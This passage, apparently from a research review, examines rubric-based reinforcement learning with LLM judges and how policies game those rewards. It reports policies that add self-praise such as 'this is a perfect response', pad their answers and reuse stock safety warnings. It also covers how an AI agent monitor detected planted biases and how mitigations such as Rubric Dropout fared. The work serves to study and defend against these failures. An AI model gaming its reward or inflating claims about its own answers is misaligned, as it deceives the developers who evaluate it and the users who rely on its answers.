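The correction treats all the credit associated with length as bias, although longer answers sometimes deserve to win, as the complete answers did in Soumik's truncated pairs. Controlling for length may remove some of better models' real advantage if they write longer answers because they include more useful detail. Experiments with padded answers avoid this problem because the researcher changes the length directly.

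A correction also adjusts only for the features in its equation. On a leaderboard that controls for headings and length, answers that flatter the judge would keep their advantage, as would stories filled with references to photons and prayers. Researchers have also won high scores from LLM judges with content-free answers that ignored the question.

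## Training experiments with rubrics graded by a language model

Tests with altered texts show that many LLM judges give credit for headings, length or far-fetched wording, but these tests don't show whether a policy would learn to produce these features. A policy writes many thousands of answers during training, so even an occasional mistake by the judge can matter. Researchers published most of the training experiments with rubrics to show that the method works, and several are good evidence that it does.

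### Gains from training on rubrics

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes rubric rewards as an established way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality. Gunjal and colleagues provided some of the early evidence. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each question based on a reference answer. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, graded them. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave each answer one mark from 1 to 10 instead of judging each criterion separately.

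The baseline was a policy trained on marks that the same judge gave without a rubric. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These gains are relative, so 31 percent would turn a score of 20 into about 26. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have gained partly by learning what GPT-4o-mini gives credit for. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence, because padding can't improve a multiple-choice answer.

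A follow-up experiment on HealthBench suggests that much of the benefit came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether or not this took the form of a rubric. Policies scored 23.9 percent when the training judge gave a single mark without a rubric or reference answer, and 35.9 percent when it had a rubric based on a reference answer. They scored 31.7 percent when the judge had no rubric but compared each answer with the reference, and 32.0 percent when it used rubrics written without a reference answer.

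*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested a similar idea on 130,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots. The policy, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B, wrote two answers to each request. A larger Qwen model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item of a checklist written for that request. For items that a program could check, such as whether a certain word appears, the program's result counted too. Training then made the higher-scoring answer more likely and the other less likely. It used only these answers, not new ones from the policy as it changed, so there was less opportunity for gaming than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

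The checklist method was the only one tested that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. Training with two leading reward models raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others. On InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, checklist training raised the share of requirements the policy met from 78.1 to 84.1 percent. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, it raised the policy's win rate from 51.3 to 54.6 percent. The gain was larger after a correction for style, from 42.8 to 48.4 percent, so longer or more heavily formatted answers probably don't explain it.

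He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained a much larger policy, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Training raised the share of complicated test prompts on which it met every criterion from 51.4 to 58.1 percent. They fine-tuned a Llama model on human verdicts to judge responses during training, but used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the test, so the evidence for the gain does not come only from the judge used in training.

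### Self-praise and other early signs of gaming

The same papers contain some of the first reports of gaming. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. For instance, an overview of a job application letter might satisfy a checklist covering experience, skills and enthusiasm by mentioning all three, even though the applicant couldn't use it as a letter. The researchers therefore added a maximum-weight requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and leave out irrelevant information.

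He and colleagues trained a policy that began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers. The reward was 1 if the judge found that an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a remark that changed the verdict on one doubtful criterion could raise the reward from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning the judge on human verdicts made it less susceptible. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against lengthy self-evaluation and one against answers that break off in the last sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments, and that without the extra criteria the policy tended to write self-praise or overlong answers. They give examples but do not say how often this happened.

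Unlike padding or long words, self-praise makes a claim about the answer's quality, which can mislead the judge only if the judge interprets it correctly.

Other developers had similar problems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone among the failures of earlier systems. It cites several sources, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025).

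In October 2026, *OPD Before RL* reported that policies still earned credit by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The researchers searched for such claims and had another model regrade the answers with instructions not to reward a claim alone. They also found that, after 600 steps of one run, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2 percent of prompts. When all eight get the same rubric score, none is above average, so only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, can change the policy.

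### Credit that stronger judges reject

These reports show that gaming happens, but not how much of the rise in reward it accounts for. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out to measure that share in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Three of them had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*. They again used Qwen2.5 7B, in its instruction-tuned version, and trained it on either about 12,500 medical prompts or about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric.

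In each field, they trained the policy once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. They chose the judges by comparing several models' verdicts on individual criteria with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used for both training and testing. It agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. In most of its errors, it gave credit that the panel refused, which a policy can exploit. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that agreed with the panel on 92.1 percent of criteria in both fields.

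Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues collected the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts. They picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and checked whether the panel agreed:

Exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel members reject only the criterion with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent. A criterion counts as exploited only if the whole panel rejects it, so the rate probably understates the undeserved credit.

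With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent improvement was credit that no panel member would have given. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

Even the policy trained with the weak judge improved at first. In medicine, the panel's score for its answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then levelled off and ended at 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with learned reward models. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the policy's score also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong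 judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The rising exploitation rate is harder to interpret than the falling scores. A criterion counts as newly credited whenever the judge credits it after a checkpoint where it did not, even if the judge had also credited it earlier. As real improvements run out, flipping verdicts on doubtful criteria will make up more of the new credit. Part of the increase could therefore reflect an end to real progress rather than faster gaming. Either way, further training with the weak judge was no longer worthwhile.

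Larger policies exploited the weak judge just as much. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the panel scored the larger models' answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used F1, a measure of accuracy on which perfect agreement scores 100. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80 in both fields, within the range of agreement between human graders. The strong training judge on its own also scored about 80, and the weak one about 75. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, the panel's rejection of some of the 15 to 28 percent of new credit may have reflected a difference of opinion.

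Checking every criterion with a panel of three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needed no judge. They had the policy write ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two should shrink as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score, by contrast, was highest at or near the end of every run.

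In this test, when the untrained policy could read the rubric, the panel gave its answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. These scores were roughly twice the best that training with the weak judge achieved when the policy could not see the rubric. The small model could already write much of what the rubrics required, so training had to teach it to guess from the question alone what the rubric would contain.

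### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that the whole panel refused. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence describing why the judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. A criterion from an imaginary medical rubric, "warns against alcohol and explains why", can illustrate the three groups.

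- In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge was satisfied with some of them. An answer might warn against alcohol but not explain why.
- In 34.6 percent, the judge treated something that the answer only implied as if the answer had stated it. An answer might say that the drug is hard on the liver, and leave the reader to work out that drinking is unwise.
- In 29.4 percent, the judge accepted something on the same subject that did not match the criterion. An answer might discuss what patients can drink with the tablets, but mention only grapefruit juice.

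In all three groups, an answer gets close to the criterion without meeting it. The short-answer graders that Higgins and Heilman tested gave some credit for words copied from the question. An LLM judge makes a subtler version of the same mistake when it accepts anything on the right subject. A policy can exploit this by briefly mentioning many subjects, which is easier than getting each one right.

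The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect basic difficulties in checking criteria rather than weaknesses particular to one model. This is plausible, but a language model wrote and sorted all the descriptions, and the way it tends to explain errors could make different ones look alike.

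### Better rubric scores and worse answers

A more accurate judge gives less undeserved credit, but it still grades only what the rubric lists. To test whether higher rubric scores meant better answers, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers before and after it was trained on medicine with the strong judge. The three panel models judged 500 pairs of these answers twice, once with the rubric and once without.

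Three judge models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4 percent when they did not. On the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the two methods agreed only 27.8 percent of the time. Because the same models made both sets of judgments, differences in the judges' ability cannot explain the reversal.

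The judges working without the rubric also marked each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The average marks were:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778, nearly three times as long, and it contained more incorrect claims.

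Overall quality declined in all four runs, but much less when the training judge was strong. In medicine, the overall mark fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points with the weak judge and about 0.3 with the strong one. Even the best of the four trained policies, trained on science with the strong judge, won only 37.6 percent of its comparisons with the untrained policy.

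However, the judges without a rubric were still guided by instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained policy's answers were close to the first kind. With more neutral instructions, the judges might have preferred the untrained policy less often, especially since some LLM judges favour longer answers by default. The expert check does not settle this, because it covered verdicts on single criteria, not opinions about whole answers. Still, the instruction is reasonable for medical advice, because few patients would want an answer nearly three times as long with more mistakes.

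The decline was smaller on HealthBench conversations, where the trained policy's overall mark fell by 0.24 points and judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy in 57 percent of pairs, excluding ties. The smaller decline is more likely due to the prompts than to HealthBench's rubrics, since the trained policy's answers to these prompts were only 1.7 times as long as before. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced than those used in training, but the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges who gave these marks never saw them.

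HealthBench's own scores rose during this run. A developer using them as an independent check would have seen steady improvement with the strong judge and no sign of the problem, because a second rubric can omit the same things as the first.

### Why presence-based criteria invite padding

To look for the cause in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what each told the judge to check. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. About half of the total weight was for stating a specific fact, and most of the rest was for listing several items, using a suitable style or including a safety warning. Criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. In HealthBench, presence-based criteria carried 76.1 percent and criteria against errors or unwanted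 content carried 22.5 percent.

Someone writing a medical rubric can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might ramble, mislead or be subtly wrong.

The policy does not see the rubric while it writes, so it can't target particular criteria and can only include more material that might meet them. Suppose a rubric has a total weight of 100, and the policy could add one more sentence about possible side effects. If the sentence has a 10 percent chance of meeting another criterion worth 5, it adds 0.5 to the expected score. If it also has a 5 percent chance of introducing the answer's first mistake, and a criterion against mistakes is worth 4, it subtracts 0.2. The sentence therefore raises the expected score on balance, and so does the next one, until the answer covers everything that a rubric might plausibly contain. Once the answer has a mistake, the criterion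 against mistakes is already lost, and further mistakes don't lower the score.

The changes during training fit this explanation. The share of presence-based criteria that the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was on safety warnings, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. Advice to consult a doctor suits almost any medical answer, so a policy can learn one stock sentence and use it everywhere, as another policy did when it added "All rights reserved" to scientific abstracts. The score on specific facts, which the policy has to know, rose by only 12.5 points.

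Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training, because hard prompts tend to have both more errors and lower rubric scores, which would otherwise hide any link between the two. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20). The other criteria had no such relation to length. The proportion of claims that were incorrect did not rise with presence-based scores, so the extra errors seem to have come from answers containing more claims.

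Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Length and presence-based scores both rose over the same training run, so they would be correlated whether or not one caused the other. A proper test would train the same policy on rubrics with different proportions of presence-based criteria and compare the answers. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between random seeds.

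The closest thing to such a test found no benefit from criteria that describe mistakes to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy on full rubrics and another on the same rubrics without these "pitfall" criteria, and both scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench. The pitfall criteria may have been too vague to help, since the language model that wrote them would have had to anticipate the policy's mistakes. HealthBench may also have missed a benefit, because its scoring mostly rewards responses for what they include and did not register the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

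Training with rubrics can also shorten answers. In a short experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts from *AdvancedIF*, with rubrics written by experts. The number of test answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, while the average answer became a third shorter. The prompts give explicit instructions about things like length, format and what to leave out, and the rubrics check whether the answer follows them, so an extra paragraph can easily lose credit. The contrast supports the idea that the content of the criteria matters, but the two experiments also differed in their policies, judges and length of training.

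Researchers have since tried changing the rubrics or the way training uses them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one method, Rubric Dropout, which omits randomly selected criteria at every step.

### Biases planted in a judge

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang and colleagues avoided both difficulties by planting a single known bias in the reward. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge checked for a particular feature, such as self-praise. The reward combined the two:

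Reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

An answer with a rubric score of 0.6 would receive a total of 1.1 if it included self-praise. The researchers could track the rubric score, their measure of real quality, separately from the total.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B as the policy and used a larger Qwen model for both judges. They tested four features, each on an instruction-following task and on HealthBench, for a total of eight settings. They dated the start of hacking to the step when the reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Because the thresholds for these two conditions were a matter of judgment, they tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result.

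Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings:

| Task | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring endings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | "Empower" and related words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
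| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures how the feature was related to quality in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one does. For example, if the feature appears in 20 percent of good answers and a third of poor ones, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones.

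Within each task, hacking started earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made them good, so it becomes more common and the policy finds the bonus sooner. When the feature mostly appears in poor answers, their low rubric scores discourage it.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is sensible, but none of the ratios is far above 1, so the results show more clearly that a link with poor answers delays hacking than that a link with good answers speeds it up. How often the policy used a feature at the start of training may also matter, since training can't reinforce something the policy never writes. Chatbots routinely end medical answers with "feel free to ask", but they rarely praise their own answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity explains the lack of hacking in the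 two settings where it didn't occur. In those settings, the bonus was for polite endings on the instruction-following task and for three-part structure on HealthBench.

Once hacking had started, most of the features spread quickly. The three-part structure spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the structure 66 percent of the time and each of the others at least 95 percent of the time. Making the bonus larger or smaller barely changed how fast the structure spread. Stock phrases are easy to produce, which could also help explain why policies and coached exam candidates so often use them to game their scores.

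Wang and colleagues used a bonus worth half the maximum rubric score. This is a large bias, so the steps in the table do not indicate how soon a policy would exploit an ordinary judge. Hacking also occurred in the two settings they repeated with a bonus of 0.3. The results come from one small policy, and real quality was again measured by an LLM judge. Two of the researchers scored a sample of the answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

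To test whether an outsider could have noticed the hacking, Wang and colleagues gave the training logs to an AI agent without telling it about the bias. The agent compared answers from different stages and placed the start of the hacking within 16 steps in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. A simpler monitor, which read samples from each stage separately, missed the hacking in three runs. A stock ending looks harmless until it turns up in most of the answers. People noticed the pattern in the placement essays at Brooklyn College in the same way, by reading them together.

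Each biased run had an unbiased counterpart, so the experiment gives better causal evidence of harm than the earlier reports. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with a bias towards self-praise. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Four of the six hacked policies did worse than the untrained policy on the task they had trained for.

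The damage did not show on Arena-Hard, where the policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction-following task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for its counterpart trained without the bias. Arena-Hard also uses an LLM judge, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to exploit.

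## Trials of ways to make rubric rewards harder to game

A stronger training judge helps, but it costs more and can't correct a flawed rubric. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the rubric or how training turns it into a reward. Most checked whether the trained policy did better on benchmarks rather than whether it gamed the reward less. A group of experiments from August 2026 comes closest to testing for gaming directly.

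### Scoring each step on part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical or science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to prompts outside the training data. The medical prompts came from HealthBench-Hard and the science prompts from ResearchQA, a set of questions about research fields. Claude was too expensive to grade every answer in training because it cost at least 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini.

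In the ordinary medical run with the 8B model, the training judge's and reference judge's scores both rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's climbed to 72 percent. In science, the reference score dropped 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 percent at step 600. Constant leniency in the training judge could not produce this pattern, because it would not make the reference judge's score fall.

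Yang and colleagues say rubric rewards get gamed because training scores answers on the same criteria at every step. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", are also generic and recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion wherever it appears, regardless of what the summary contains.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, ignores a new random share of a prompt's criteria each time the prompt comes up, always keeping at least three, and computes the weighted fraction from the rest. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra compute.

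All answers to a prompt must be scored on the same reduced rubric, because training compares them. Suppose a rubric has six equal criteria. Answer A meets the first four, and answer B meets the first three. If the program scored A on the last three criteria and B on the first three, A would earn 1/3 and B would earn 1, so training would favour the worse answer. When both are scored on the same criteria, A always scores at least as high as B.

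Dropout makes the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion more erratic than the reward for broad improvement. One answer might lead its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four. If every criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

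The table gives the reference judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in percent:

| Test | Policy | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

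Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8B policies trained with dropout still fell by 18.0 and 16.4 points from their peaks. When Yang and colleagues extended the runs with no dropout and with 50 percent dropout to two passes through the training data, the dropout runs stayed ahead.

Nearly all of these figures come from single runs. In the one setting that was repeated, the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped, the average fell from 26.2 in the first run to 23.1 in the second, which was no better than without dropout. The 2-point gain for the 8B model in medicine could therefore be chance. The apparent advantage of dropping 50 percent could be chance too, since the 8B medical results for rates from 20 to 60 percent ranged only from 27.7 to 30.1. The science results are more convincing, because dropout helped in all six comparisons and the largest gain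 was 7 points.

Much undeserved credit remained. For the 8B model with half the criteria dropped, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected fell from 40.4 to 37.2 percent in medicine and from 37.3 to 29.5 percent in science. The reference judge also used rubrics, so it could have missed faults that no criterion covered, as happened with HealthBench when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge.

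The largest gains were at least on criteria about substance. By step 600, the 8B policy with half its criteria dropped met 44.0 percent of the medical criteria on taking account of the patient's context, while the untreated policy met 31.3 percent. The two policies did almost equally well on communication. Late in training, every science answer from the untreated 8B policy reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

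Random dropping works less well when a rubric's criteria overlap. In one rubric, for a question about rolling a die, one criterion required a logical, step-by-step order and another required at least four numbered sections. If each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so both would be dropped half the time. It beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point difference was in the 4B medical setting, and averaging two runs of each method reduces it to less than a point.

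A policy learns what its rubric rewards from thousands of scores, without being shown the rubric, so the older defence of keeping the scoring rule secret offers little protection.

### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropout doesn't change the rubric's wording, so it can't fill in anything the rubric omits. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that tries to find these omissions before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious. A third revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new wording. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no change.

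For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but says it is in Asia would get full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a criterion that catches the mistake.

The researchers first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 77.1 percent for repaired ones. The deliberately flawed answers seem to matter, because accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacking model described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8 percent when it wrote answers that passed the rubric but had no deliberate fault. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the rubrics did not improve simply by becoming longer.

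Three small Qwen models then trained on 2,000 chatbot requests. Using the repaired rubrics instead of the direct ones raised the 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 32.9 to 39.6 percent. Its length-corrected win rate rose less, from 30.2 to 33.6 percent. Average scores on HealthBench-Hard, which was not used in training, rose from 29.6 to 32.2 percent.

*Rubric Armor* calls this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking, which is fair because nobody tracked the reward against a reference judge. At 128 prompts per step, three passes through the data also took only about 47 steps, which may have been too few for much gaming to develop, even with the unrepaired rubrics. The untreated medical policy in the dropout experiments kept improving until about step 240, although steps in the two experiments may not cover the same number of answers.

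The method also depends on the attacking model predicting what a policy will do, as ACTA's developers had to when they trained their grader on simulated cheating. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played every role except the judge applying the rubric, so a fault it tends to overlook could survive every round.

### Rewriting rubrics during training

A rubric that changes during training can be adapted to the policy's behavior. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with rubrics written by people. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to each prompt. One answer in each pair came from the current policy and the other from either the starting model or the policy at the previous step. o3-mini then turned the differences into new criteria, usually about eight after duplicates were removed.

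In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the fixed rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid scores the same as one that doesn't. Some of the criteria that o3-mini added address this kind of padding, including one against "over-specification and over-enumeration".

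Rezaei and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much a training update made with an incomplete rubric can differ from the one a complete rubric would produce. The limit is proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit only if that criterion is part of what makes an answer good and the judge applies it correctly.

They trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval:

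| Reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| The same, plus criteria added during training (two versions) | 54.0 and 55.0 | 31.5 and 30.4 |

With fixed human-written rubrics, the policy's win rate rose by 16.4 points, but none of that gain remained after correcting for length. This is what one would expect if the policy had mostly learned to write more, although the correction can also remove deserved credit. Adding criteria during training raised the win rate by a further 8 or 9 points, of which 2.4 to 3.5 remained after the correction, a real but much smaller improvement over fixed rubrics.

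After training on science rubrics, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, where padding can't help, was 36.2 percent with fixed rubrics and up to 38.1 percent with changing ones, a difference of about four questions out of 198. The experiments didn't measure gaming directly.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model searched for material on each question and wrote initial criteria from what it found. At each step, GPT-4.1 read all the answers the model in training gave to a question and wrote new positive and negative criteria. The positive criteria rewarded useful information in an answer that the rubric didn't yet cover, and the negative criteria penalised bad habits, such as copying passages word for word from a source to make citations look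 accurate.

To keep the rubric short, the program deleted added criteria on which all the answers scored the same and kept those on which they differed most. Without the evolving criteria, average benchmark scores were up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. Shao and colleagues attribute the widening to the new knowledge that the rubrics captured. It could also reflect less gaming, which tends to get worse with time, but they didn't test the negative criteria separately or report how often the policy copied text. They also found that a higher training reward did not always mean higher benchmark scores.

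Giving more weight to the criteria that separate answers may have its own risks. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested POW3R, which does this while leaving the rubric's content fixed. Late in training, its reference score in medicine was 27.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for ordinary training. They suggest that POW3R may have put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to game, although a difference that small could be chance.

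### Adding penalties for known tricks

He and colleagues used a simpler kind of penalty, adding two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and one against cut-off answers. Because their reward was all-or-nothing, an answer that failed either criterion earned nothing. Under a reward based on the weighted fraction of criteria met, with ten equal criteria, it would have lost only a tenth of the full reward for each failure.

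The evidence that the extra criteria worked consists of examples. When asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, a policy trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. A policy trained without them followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, told the teacher that it had followed the instructions, revised one joke, and repeated the whole set until the output broke off. Without a count over many prompts, these examples can't show how much gaming remained.

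He et al. compared ways of computing the reward. A policy trained with a fractional reward, which gave partial credit, met every criterion on 53.6 percent of test prompts, compared with 58.1 percent for a policy trained with an all-or-nothing reward. The test gave no partial credit, which favoured the all-or-nothing policy.

The fixed general requirements in the AlpacaEval comparison came from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which introduced them to stop policies from writing overviews instead of answers. Adding them lowered the policy's win rate by 2 points but raised its length-corrected win rate by 2.3 points. This is consistent with the policy padding its answers less and losing some credit because the judge favors long answers.

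A penalty for a known trick covers only what somebody has noticed, as with ETS's detector for BABEL essays. It also has to be added while some answers still avoid the trick, because once every answer contains it, they all lose the same amount and the penalty has no effect. In *DR Tulu*, the program would even delete the criterion at that point.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, report that rubric rewards "substantially mitigate reward over-optimization", which seems to conflict with the evidence that policies game them. Their argument begins with what training does to the probability of an answer. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is:

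New probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and two answers have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, training multiplies the probability of the first relative to the second by about 55. The trained policy therefore mostly chooses the highest-scoring answers, so mistakes in ranking those answers do the most damage. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a reward could misrank most answers and still work almost perfectly if it ordered the best 10 percent correctly.

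Ordinary rubrics often can't tell two strong answers apart, because both meet every item. In one case, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, which point to a dangerous clot behind the eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared them and revised the rubric, adding, among other things, that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis. Under the revised rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The full method repeats this comparison and revision with the top two answers from a varied pool written by leading models.

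The trained model was Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. On health questions, the model won 21.7 percent of comparisons when trained with unrefined rubrics, 26.5 percent with rubrics refined once using strong answers, and 34.4 percent with rubrics refined four times using strong and varied answers. On pairs of good answers, refinement raised the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 from 40.3 to 47.9 percent, counting ties as errors.

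Longer runs are the best evidence on gaming, because a study that stopped early would have missed the decline with fully refined rubrics. With unrefined rubrics, or rubrics refined only once, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell rapidly. With the fully refined rubrics, they held up much longer but eventually declined, following the same rise and fall as in the other experiments.

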